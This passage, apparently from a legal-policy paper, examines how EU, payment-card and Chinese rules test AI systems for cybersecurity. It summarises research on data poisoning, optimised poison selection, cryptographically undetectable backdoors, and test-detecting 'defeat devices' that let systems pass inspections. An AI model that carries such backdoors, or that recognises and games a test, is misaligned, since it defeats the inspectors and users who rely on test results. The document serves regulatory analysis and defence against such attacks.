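The Act's technical standards have been even slower to arrive than the Act itself. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research service, which gave the two bodies almost two years to meet their first deadline, in April 2025. They missed it. In June 2025 the Commission set another deadline, for August 2025, and they missed that too. The cybersecurity draft was due to go out for comment by 27 August 2025, according to its catalogue entry, but went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

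The delay affected nearly every requirement for high-risk systems, including those that name no attacks, so lists do not seem to be the cause. Still, a committee that needs years to write a list will presumably need a long time to update it. The only standard to appear by October 2026 covers quality management and mostly contains process requirements. It may have come first because a committee can describe how a firm should manage quality without settling which technical defences work.

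The Digital Omnibus postponed the general property requirement in Article 15(5) as well as the list that follows it, partly for lack of standards, so both will start to apply on the same day. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a critic of the Act, complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that its list is out of date. But the postponement did not change the wording of Article 15(5), so anything missing from it in 2024 is still missing.

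If anything, the general sentence needs a standard more than the list does, because it gives engineers less guidance.

The two forms differ more once a first standard exists. If a researcher then publishes a new kind of attack, developers under a closed list do not have to address it until somebody adds an entry. A property requirement covers the attack immediately, provided that the attacker and the damage fall within the requirement's terms. Inspectors would still need a new test, which takes time to write under either form.

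Some of the delay came from a shortage of mature defences, not from the form of the rule. Bezombes and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfinished research on data poisoning and adversarial examples might leave gaps in the standards, although both attacks had been on the list since 2021. A committee writing a standard for a property requirement would have faced the same shortage of defences. Nolte and colleagues also expect standards to struggle to keep pace with the technology.

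As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service, and was pointing developers to a code of practice. The firm with the job-application sorter may eventually have a cybersecurity standard for the sorter, but nobody has requested one for the language model the sorter uses.

### How much a family of attacks covers

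The claim that new attacks fall outside the list is most convincing when the list names specific techniques. A list that names families of attacks can cover more, as "data poisoning" covered both planted-document attacks. The Act's list may also cover prompt injection, because it includes inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". If an applicant hides instructions in a CV and the sorter follows them, most people would call that a mistake, though a provider could argue that the sorter correctly followed the instructions in the text.

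A committee can also cover new attacks by broadening the definition of an attack family. The Act limits model poisoning to pre-trained components, but the CEN-CENELEC draft extends it to the manipulation of model parameters, model architectures and "training processes". Under the draft, ShadowMask would count as model poisoning whether or not the victim trained the model further. The definition probably also covers the data-ordering attack, but it doesn't cover accidental subliminal learning, because the manipulation must be intentional.

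The draft also defines "model flaw", as Nolte and colleagues had asked. The term means a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. A note adds that flaws can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", a phrase that could describe almost any unwanted behaviour. An inspector could use it to deal with an attack nobody had foreseen, but an engineer would learn very little from it about what to build.

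Diver (1983), in *Optimal Administrative Precision*, identified three qualities a good legal rule needs. A rule is *transparent* if its words mean the same thing to everyone. It is *accessible* if people can easily apply it to their own situation. It is *congruent* if following it produces the behaviour the rule-maker wanted. Improving one quality often makes another worse.

Diver used rules on when airline pilots must stop flying to illustrate the problem. A ban on pilots over sixty is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some fit pilots and lets some unfit younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" matches the aim much better, but airlines and doctors will disagree about what it means. A table combining many medical measurements could be clear and close to the aim, but it would be hard to use.

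Security rules involve similar choices. A ban on the trigger "Harlow Vale Institute" is like the age limit, because anyone can check it but it misses most of the danger. The general sentence of Article 15(5) is like the ban on unreasonable risk. The draft standard, which has 25 pairings of heading and task, is closer to the medical table.

Broader attack families also last longer but are harder to understand. The draft standard's use of "model poisoning" will probably last longer than the Act's, but firms will have more reason to argue about what the term requires.

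### Whether developers stop at the list

The argument also assumes that developers will do only what a list requires. They have an incentive to do so, because defences cost money and an inspector who works from the list will not reward a firm for anything else. European law strengthens this incentive through the presumption of conformity. A provider that has followed a harmonised standard in full gains no further presumption by defending against an attack the standard omits.

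An incentive to focus on listed attacks does not show that firms do so. To test whether they do, a researcher would need to compare how well similar firms defend against listed and unlisted attacks, ideally before and after the list changes. The history of a standard can show only what its drafters expected firms to do.

#### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has one of the better-documented histories. Businesses that handle payment card data have to follow it. An industry body issues the standard and can change it without a legislature's approval.

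The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard*, version 3.2.1 (2018), had ten numbered items on common coding vulnerabilities. Some were specific, such as the item on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Others were broad, such as "improper access control". One item covered every vulnerability that a business's own review had rated "high risk", so it could cover new vulnerabilities without a revision to the standard.

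A note in the standard said that the ten items were best practice at publication and that businesses had to use current best practice as it changed. The accompanying guidance called the ten a "minimum baseline" and made each organisation responsible for following new trends. The drafters presumably added these warnings because they feared that some firms would treat the list as complete.

The instructions for assessors may have encouraged firms, especially those short of time, to concentrate on the ten listed items. Assessors had to check that developers' training was up to date, but they also had to go through the ten items one by one, looking for particular techniques under most of them.

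In March 2022, version 4.0 replaced the ten items with a single requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) records that the new requirement "generalized the language describing each type of attack". The Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, lists six categories after the words "including but not limited to". Comparing the two texts shows roughly where each old item went.

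| Item in version 3.2.1 | Category in version 4.0.1 |
|---|---|
| Injection flaws | Injection attacks |
| Buffer overflows | Attacks on data and data structures |
| Insecure cryptographic storage | Attacks on cryptography usage |
| Cross-site scripting; cross-site request forgery | Attacks on business logic |
| Improper access control; broken authentication and session management | Attacks on access control mechanisms |
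| Vulnerabilities that the business rates "high risk" | Kept as a category |
| Insecure communications; improper error handling | No category of their own |

A list can lose specific advice when it becomes more general, as the last row shows. The 2018 version included an instruction not to reveal information through error messages, one of the leaks that Manger's attack on RSA used. The six newer categories don't mention error messages, though a careful developer could still find the subject under one of them.

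The official record only partly supports critics of lists who could cite this history as a case of broader wording replacing a failed list. The PCI Security Standards Council classified the merger of the ten items as "clarification or guidance", not as an "evolving requirement", the category that includes changes to keep the standard up to date with emerging threats and technologies. Other changes in the same revision fit the critics' account better. For example, the Council replaced "anti-virus" with "anti-malware" to allow for a broader range of technologies, and classified that change as an evolving requirement.

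The revision also added a requirement that names a specific attack. Businesses must detect phishing, in which attackers trick staff into revealing information, and protect staff against it. Phishing was decades old by then. Version 4.0 appeared almost four years after version 3.2.1, and the phishing requirement was only a recommended practice until 31 March 2025. A private body can therefore take years to add a familiar attack to its list, even though it doesn't need a parliament's approval.

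Version 4.0 also introduced the "customized approach", which lets a business comply by meeting a stated objective with its own methods. For the merged requirement, the objective in the PCI Security Standards Council's current text is that custom software "cannot be exploited via common attacks and related vulnerabilities". This is close to a property requirement, but the word "common" limits it. The objective would come to cover a new attack as it spread, without anyone amending the text, but businesses would have a duty to defend against the attack only after it had become common.

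#### Reasons to go beyond the list

Firms also have their own reasons to defend against attacks that no rule names. Customers may leave after a breach, insurers may ask about precautions, and a court may find a firm negligent even if it followed a standard. These pressures are probably strongest where victims can tell what happened to them, and applicants rejected by the sorter usually cannot.

The more important objection is that a list still does some good if a firm that stops at it would otherwise have done less. Suppose a ten-person firm has only a general duty to be "resilient". It might hire an expert and defend against attacks that no committee has considered, or it might just change its passwords. Replacing the list with a property requirement would close the gap in the list's coverage only if the firm did the first.

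A property requirement can legally oblige a developer to resist a new attack from the day somebody invents it, but the developer may not know about the attack or have any defence against it. If inspectors cannot detect a breach either, the gap in the firm's defences remains even though the law now covers the attack. The argument's premises therefore support only the more modest conclusion that closed lists of techniques leave gaps in legal duties, and that property requirements close many of those gaps on paper.

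### When detail is worth its cost

Keeping a list up to date also costs money, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often people use the list. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of deciding what a law requires before people act with the costs of deciding afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is set in advance, while a ban on "excessive speed" leaves drivers to guess what is allowed and courts to decide later. Kaplow called the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard, which is a different sense of the word from the technical standards of CEN and CENELEC.

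Settling the content of a law in advance takes more work at the start, because somebody has to study the roads and choose a number, but it saves effort every time a driver, a police officer or a judge applies the law. A speed limit is therefore more worthwhile on a busy road than on a track that few people use.

Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question from when the law gets its content. The sorter's property requirement, with its limits of 1,000 web pages and 1% of applications, is settled in advance just as a list of attacks is, while the meaning of an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is left for later. Kaplow's analysis therefore applies mainly to the choice between a detailed rule, whether it lists attacks or states a property, and an open-ended duty such as the general sentence of Article 15(5).

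#### A break-even calculation

The sooner new research makes a list of attacks outdated, the more assessments a year are needed to recover its cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detailed list costs 2 million euros more to write than an open-ended duty, but saves 20,000 euros on every assessment because the firm and the inspector don't have to argue about which attacks matter. The list recovers its extra cost after 100 assessments. To save money overall, it needs more than about 33 assessments a year if the authority has to rewrite it every three years, or more than 200 if the authority has to rewrite it every six months.

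In general, if the extra writing cost is *F*, the saving per assessment is *s* and the time between revisions is *T* years, a list is worthwhile when the number of assessments a year, *n*, satisfies

*n* > *F* / (*sT*)

Faster research shortens *T*, which makes a list more expensive. The example probably exaggerates the effect, since revising a text usually costs less than writing it. If each revision cost 500,000 euros, the thresholds for later revisions would fall to about 8 and 50 assessments a year.

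The calculation also omits the harm from attacks that the list misses, and this is the cost that most worries the critics. Suppose λ new kinds of attack appear each year outside the list, and each does *h* euros of harm a year until the next revision adds it. An attack that appears *t* years after a revision does harm for the remaining *T* − *t* years. Over the whole interval the expected harm is λ*hT*²/2, or λ*hT*/2 per year. The list is then worthwhile when

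*ns* > *F*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

Doubling the time between revisions halves the yearly cost of writing but doubles the yearly harm. The table shows how many assessments a year are needed for the list to be worth its cost, assuming each revision still costs 2 million euros and two new kinds of attack appear each year.

| Time between revisions | Ignoring harm | Each missed attack does €100,000 of harm a year | Each does €1 million |
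|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 200 | 203 | 225 |
| Eighteen months | 67 | 74 | 142 |
| Three years | 33 | 48 | 183 |

When missed attacks do little harm, slow revision is still the cheapest of the three options. If each missed attack does a million euros of harm, revising every three years costs more than revising every eighteen months. The cheapest possible interval is √(2*F*/λ*h*), which is about four and a half years in the first case and seventeen months in the second.

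The harm in this calculation, *h*, should include only what the open-ended duty would have prevented. If firms ignored that duty or did not know how to meet it, the attacks would have succeeded anyway and *h* would be close to zero. The case against slow revision therefore depends on whether inspectors can enforce the open-ended duty.

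## Checking compliance when the rule names the attack

Enforcement looks much simpler when a rule names the attack. An inspector carries out the attack, measures its success rate and compares it with an acceptance criterion. If two inspectors each tested the job-application sorter with 1,000 applications that mention the Harlow Vale Institute, they should get nearly the same result, and neither would have to decide what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is.

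However, this test shows only whether someone has already planted that particular backdoor. A rule that requires systems to *resist* data poisoning needs a different test, in which the inspector poisons some training data, has a copy of the model trained on it and checks whether the backdoor appears. This is practical when the training is a short fine-tuning run. In *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, each small run took about three minutes and each full run forty minutes on a single processor. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for every attack on a list would take far too much computing, and a firm that bought its model could not do it. The inspector could instead send harmless marked pages through the firm's data collection and count how many get past the screening. That would take less computing, but it would test only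 the filter, not what the model learns from the pages that get through.

### What the test has to fix

A success rate means little without the test's conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a finished model comply with requests it should refuse. The paper re-examines a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study gave the first method 392 attempts at each request and the second method one. Extra attempts raise the success rate, as they did for Hu and colleagues' agent, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

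Chouldechova and colleagues also tried harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent one model each request 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the same model received each of the same requests once and 31% succeeded, although the two studies judged success slightly differently.

A test of resistance to poisoning must specify even more conditions, because the attacker acts before the model is finished. One is what the attacker knows. Seeing a model's weights helps an attacker, but practice can partly replace that access. Muhamed and colleagues attacked Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a service that let them submit fine-tuning data and query the resulting model without seeing its weights. They added two poisoned examples to 200 clean ones. When they chose the two at random,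 the backdoor worked on 16% of prompts on average, but when they used 200 trial runs to choose them, it worked on 72%. A test should therefore state how many trial runs the attacker gets as well as what the attacker can see.

The result can also depend on the poison budget. In one experiment on a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues built a poison set one example at a time, keeping the most effective addition at each step. The backdoor worked on no prompts with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The model would therefore have passed a test that allowed the attacker two examples and failed one that allowed four. The budget should also be a number of examples rather than a percentage, for the reason given in the study of 250 planted documents.

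The trigger and the stage of training matter just as much. Under a 15% limit, Hu and colleagues' largest backdoored agent would have passed a test that used the rare punctuation as the trigger and badly failed one that used the file path. It would also have looked much safer before supervised fine-tuning than after. If a rule lets developers choose the trigger or when to test, they can choose the easiest test.

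The number of trials limits what an inspector can conclude from a good result. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no successes.

An inspector checking for poisoning should repeat the training as well as the questions. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data around some of their poison sets, then trained the model on the result. When every update used the whole dataset, the attack never worked. When updates used small random batches, as most developers' do, the attack succeeded up to 71% of the time in some runs on the same data. An inspector who trained only one copy of the model could have missed the attack.

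Finally, somebody has to decide whether each trial succeeded. The sorter makes this easy because a rank is a number, but testers of language models often use another model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect as a formula:

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% (*t* = 90%, *f* = 30%) and 46% (*t* = 76%, *f* = 16%). A limit of 50% would fail the first system and pass the second, although they are equally vulnerable.

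### The draft European standard's testing clause

Clause 11 of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, sets requirements for verification and testing. Its headings mostly follow the families of attack in the AI Act, with separate ones for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and "model or algorithm exploitation", which probably corresponds to model flaws. Another heading covers "composite and red-team testing". Red-teamers try to break a system in any way they can think of, so they could find attacks that aren't on any list.

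The headings give some idea of how much the draft fixes in advance.

| Condition of the test | Closest heading in clause 11 |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | "Attacker knowledge assumptions", but only under adversarial testing |
| Poison budget | None of its own; possibly within "Poisoning resistance testing" |
| Trigger | None of its own; possibly within "Poisoning resistance testing" |
| Stage of the model | "Life cycle triggers", which presumably covers when to test |
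| Number of trials | None of its own; possibly within "Test design and execution", again under adversarial testing |
| Pass mark | "Acceptance criteria" |

According to the page numbers in the contents list, the section on poisoning resistance takes up less than a page. So does the section on acceptance criteria, which has to cover every family of attack and every kind of high-risk system. That seems too little text to set a numerical pass mark for each, so providers will probably have to set and justify their own criteria. The draft's scope calls for "objective criteria", and a criterion that a provider writes down before the test is objective in one sense, but two firms with identical results could then reach opposite verdicts. The clause may still change, since the public comment period in Germany ended only on 15 July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's German catalogue entry.

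Researchers who have tried to turn the Act into a checklist have left the same gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's duties with ways of verifying them, which it divides into *controls*, such as documents and procedures, and *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. Under robustness to attacks it lists a single test, red teaming, in which the assessor examines whether the developer has carried out adversarial testing. A developer whose system failed that adversarial testing could still satisfy this requirement as written.

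### How the choice of attack changes the result

Even when a test fixes the trigger, the budget and the stage, the tester still chooses which examples to poison, and that choice can greatly change the result. Researchers usually pick the examples at random. Muhamed and colleagues varied only which examples were poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger, the intended behaviour and the number of poisoned examples the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

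Their main experiments used a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters and three backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it answer with a command that deletes files, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. To find strong poison sets, the researchers ran about 1,500 small trials and used the results to train a second model to predict how well a set would work. They ranked a very large number of sets by its predictions and tried only the most promising ones at full scale. The table compares this method with random choice and with TRAK, an established method that estimates the effect of each example separately.

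| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Random sets (average) | TRAK | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 9 | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Gives a destructive command | 9 | 29% | 43% | 69% |
| Agrees to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 56% | 58% |

Learned selection beat random choice by about 41 percentage points on average, though it barely beat TRAK on the third backdoor. The small-scale trials are even more worrying for an inspector. For the refusal backdoor, 82% of the random sets never worked, while the best set the researchers found with 1,500 trials worked on 72% of prompts. An inspector who tried one random set would probably have recorded a success rate of zero. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost an attacker roughly $75 to $150 in computing.

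The attacker does need a similar model to practise on. When the researchers tried poison sets chosen for the LLaMA model on nine other models, the sets beat the best of ten random sets on six models for two of the backdoors, but on only four for the destructive command. The study covers only fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test their poison sets against defences designed to stop such attacks.

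*Be Kind, Rewrite* tests one such defence against five published backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Before the main model is fine-tuned, a separate language model rewrites every training example, which should remove triggers and harmful content. In the strongest version, the rewriter also sees similar examples from a collection known to be harmless. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence, 40.2% when the rewriter worked without the harmless examples, and 30.7% when it had them.

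The defence added fairly little time in a timing test, raising the total for rewriting, training and use from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Models fine-tuned on rewritten text did no worse on average on seven general benchmarks. The defence also helped against poison that has no trigger and makes a model more willing to do harm. After fine-tuning on data of which 2% was malicious, the four models complied with 57–76% of harmful requests, compared with 26–35% with rewriting. The paper includes a proof that showing the rewriter harmless examples makes its output more likely to be harmless, but the proof sets no limit on how often an attack can succeed.

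This defence would pass a named-attack rule that limited the average attack success rate to 40%. But a defence could pass such a rule even if one attack always worked. Five attacks would average 30.7% if one always worked and the other four succeeded about 13% of the time. A rule should therefore apply its limit to each attack separately.

Rewriting lowered attack success by about 44 points in one study, and careful selection of poison raised it by about 41 in the other. These figures don't show how well rewriting would work against carefully chosen poison, because the experiments used different models and attacks and neither team tested the other's method. The main experiments in *Be Kind, Rewrite* also used only existing attacks, not ones designed to get past rewriting. Defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them, as *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*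 (2024) documents for backdoor detectors. The 30.7% is therefore best read as the success rate of attackers who don't know about the defence.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that any claim about vulnerability has to specify how much effort the attacker put into optimising the attack. A legal test has to specify this too. A rule that names "data poisoning with nine examples" is incomplete unless it also states how hard the tester must search for the best nine. Developers who test their own systems have little reason to search hard.

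### China's sampling rules

China's rules contain more numbers than the EU's. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which applies to services offered to the public. A national standard followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

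Both documents set the same sample sizes and pass rates for training data. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The 2024 document gives these figures in its main text. The 2025 standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, but puts them in an appendix marked "for reference".

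An inspector could repeat this test easily, and it has a clear acceptance criterion. It would almost never reveal planted documents, however. Suppose a dataset contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes even one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 1%

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the firm would need to sample about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours of reading, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

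Even finding a poisoned document in the sample would not change the result, because the required pass rate of 96% allows 160 of the 4,000 items to fail. The software check covers 10 million documents, which would include about 25 of the poisoned ones. But the software uses keywords and classifiers to look for prohibited content, and it would have to reject more than 200,000 documents before the dataset failed.

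The rule does check how common certain kinds of content are. An item passes if it contains none of the listed risks, which include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and privacy violations. A sample of 4,000 items is quite good for this. When the share of failing items is near the 4% limit, the sample estimates it to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the dataset is. If 5% of a dataset contained listed content, the dataset would have less than a 1% chance of passing the manual check.

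The drafters were not trying to catch 250 documents among 100 million, so it would be unfair to call the rule a failure. But using its figures in a rule on data poisoning would be a mistake. The pass rates are based on the assumption that a small share of prohibited content has a correspondingly small effect on a model, but a backdoor can depend on a tiny number of documents.

The 2025 standard has a separate requirement for backdoors, which the 2024 document did not include. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. Although the requirement names an attack, the assessor checks the provider's process, reading its technical plans and training records to see whether it has a detection method and has used it. The Standardization Administration of China sets no trigger, success rate or pass mark.

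The same standard sets a much more exact test for what a model writes. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A numerical threshold is possible here because an assessor can read an answer and decide whether it contains prohibited content, whereas an assessor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no comparable results to count.

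### Preparing for a known test

Another weakness of fixed tests is that the people who must pass them can prepare for them. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. US law limits a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked with a standard laboratory test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

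Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The EPA's notice to the company, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, said that these inputs "precisely track" the federal procedure. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software. In effect, each car had a backdoor in reverse, because the test conditions triggered compliance with the emissions rules.

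The developer of a poisoned model is usually a victim, unlike Volkswagen, which cheated its regulator. But an honest developer could still get a similarly misleading result. If a rule published a list of triggers, the developer could train its sorter to ignore them, believing this fixed a security problem, and the sorter would still respond to a trigger not on the list.

Regulators discovered Volkswagen's emissions software because researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars outside the laboratory in 2014 and found results that raised questions about emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted using the software after the authorities demanded an explanation. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed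 to look for such devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. US law prohibited the devices themselves, so passing the laboratory test was no defence.

A regulator of AI could make it harder for firms to prepare for its tests by publishing how it generates them but not the tests themselves. For the sorter, it might announce that it will use invented college names, up to 250 planted pages and 300 trials, then choose the names on the day of the test. The firm would know what to defend against without knowing the exact tests, and the regulator could publish the details afterwards so that others could repeat them. Choosing everything at random would make the sorter look safer than it is, as Muhamed and colleagues' results show, so the regulator would also need to include some poison sets chosen for their strength.

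China's rules call for monthly updates to the bank of test questions, which makes memorised answers less useful. But TC260 allowed providers to run the assessment themselves with question banks they had built, and a provider that writes its own questions can easily prepare for the updates.

### What a pass establishes

If the sorter passes a well-designed poisoning test, the result supports a fairly narrow claim, for example that this version, after fine-tuning, moved fewer than 1% of applications when an attacker with a stated budget planted pages of a stated kind. It doesn't show that the sorter resists data poisoning in general, and it may not apply to the next version, because retraining can introduce new poison or change how the model responds to the old poison.

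Even when a rule states a property instead of naming attacks, one attack by someone the rule covers may be enough to prove a breach, if it succeeds more often than the rule permits. An inspector can therefore use attack tests to show that a system violates either kind of rule, although passing them is evidence of compliance mainly when the rule names the attack. This is a good reason to keep such tests even in a country whose statute names no attacks.

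In a dispute, an authority that has to overcome the presumption of conformity has a much stronger case with a recorded attack that another laboratory can rerun than with an expert's opinion that the defences look weak. The firm benefits too, because its own experts can repeat the test and look for mistakes. A court can decide whether a firm ran a required test and reported the result honestly without first deciding how much cybersecurity is appropriate.

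Regulators can also learn from comparable test results. Buscemi and colleagues argue that the AI Act depends on authorities refining their expectations through experience, and that this requires structured, comparable and traceable evidence. If fifty firms ran the same poisoning test, a regulator could see which defences worked, whether an update had made a product worse and whether the pass mark was realistic. If each firm chose its own trigger, budget and number of attempts, the regulator would have no sound way to rank the results.

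## Checking compliance when the rule states a property

A property requirement covers every attacker in a class, but an inspector can test only some of them. For the job-application sorter, the rule about people who can publish up to 1,000 web pages involves two sweeping claims. The first is that no name an applicant might mention sets off hidden behaviour in the finished sorter. The second is that no set of 1,000 pages, including pages nobody has written yet, could plant such behaviour during training.

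### What random testing can establish

Suppose an inspector submits 1,000 randomly chosen applications and the sorter ranks all of them sensibly. As with a run of failed attacks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the sorter fails on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary applications.

The same result is almost no evidence about whether the sorter has a trigger. Suppose one application in a million mentions the Harlow Vale Institute, and the sorter puts every one of those at the top. Its failure rate on random applications is then one in a million, well within the 0.3% limit. The inspector's sample has about a 0.1% chance of containing such an application, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about three million. But an attacker who types the name into an application succeeds every time. The 0.3% limit holds only for applications chosen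 the way the inspector chose them, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds.

A secret trigger is even harder to find by chance. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of twenty lowercase letters, so an inspector who tried a billion per second would need about 600 billion years to try them all.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and tests it on applications held back for the purpose. These tests measure the classifier's accuracy but will miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs. The bank could try to catch such behaviour by examining the model itself, for instance by studying its weights.

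### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even examining the weights can fail to reveal a backdoor. In their setting, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A malicious company delivers a working classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the decision on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no program that runs in a feasible time can tell the classifier from one that an honest company trained.

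#### When the inspector can only submit inputs

One of their constructions works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as that message's signature, and it changes the model's answer if the signature is valid.

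An inspector without the key cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, an inspector who can read the weights might notice the signature-checker, because this construction does not hide it.

The client might try to remove the backdoor by training the model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the company can prevent this too, by rebuilding any network, at a similar size, so that the usual method of further training leaves it unchanged.

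#### When the inspector has the weights

The stronger construction defeats an inspector who has the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ_i *w*_i cos(2π(*g*_i · *x* + *b*_i)) )

Here *x* is the input. An honest company draws the numbers *g*_i and *b*_i at random and trains only the weights *w*_i. The malicious company runs the same procedure on the same data but draws its random numbers from a doctored source. These numbers look random but share a hidden pattern, so adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the decision.

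Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and use them to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The backdoor is weaker than the signature version in one way, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

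#### What the theorem leaves open

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no general inspection method can certify every finished model from an untrusted supplier. This is a serious problem for a rule requiring the firm to show that the language model it bought contains no backdoor.

The theorem is much weaker evidence about the models that firms buy. The result for inspectors who have the weights covers networks with a single layer of random features, whereas developers of language models train many layers over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Their attacker also runs the training and so has access to its random numbers, which someone who can only publish web pages does not.

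Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference in access matters. Kaneko considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. The model must learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so such an attacker cannot plant a rule that no one else could feasibly reconstruct.

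Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. When it was cryptographically hard to learn, the defender did no better than chance, but the attacker could not plant the rule either.

Kaneko's result is reassuring about some planted documents, but it does not give inspectors a test, because the defender needs examples already marked as triggers and an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor has none. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover poisoned examples that differ in kind from the inputs the attacker will later use. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents seem to be of this sort, since they were ordinary prose and the backdoor appeared when an agent was working in a terminal.

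### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose *n* is 100 and someone wants 40 + 25. They pick a random number, say 17, and ask the program for 40 + 17 and 25 − 17. They then ask it to add the results, 57 and 8, which gives 65. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. It doesn't matter whether the program is wrong about 40 + 25, because the procedure doesn't rely on that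 answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, such as a weighted sum of scores. To get a safe prediction for one input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, queries the model on those two, and extends the line through their outputs to the original input. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Corrupting the model's output for one chosen input doesn't help an attacker, because the defender never queries the model on that input.

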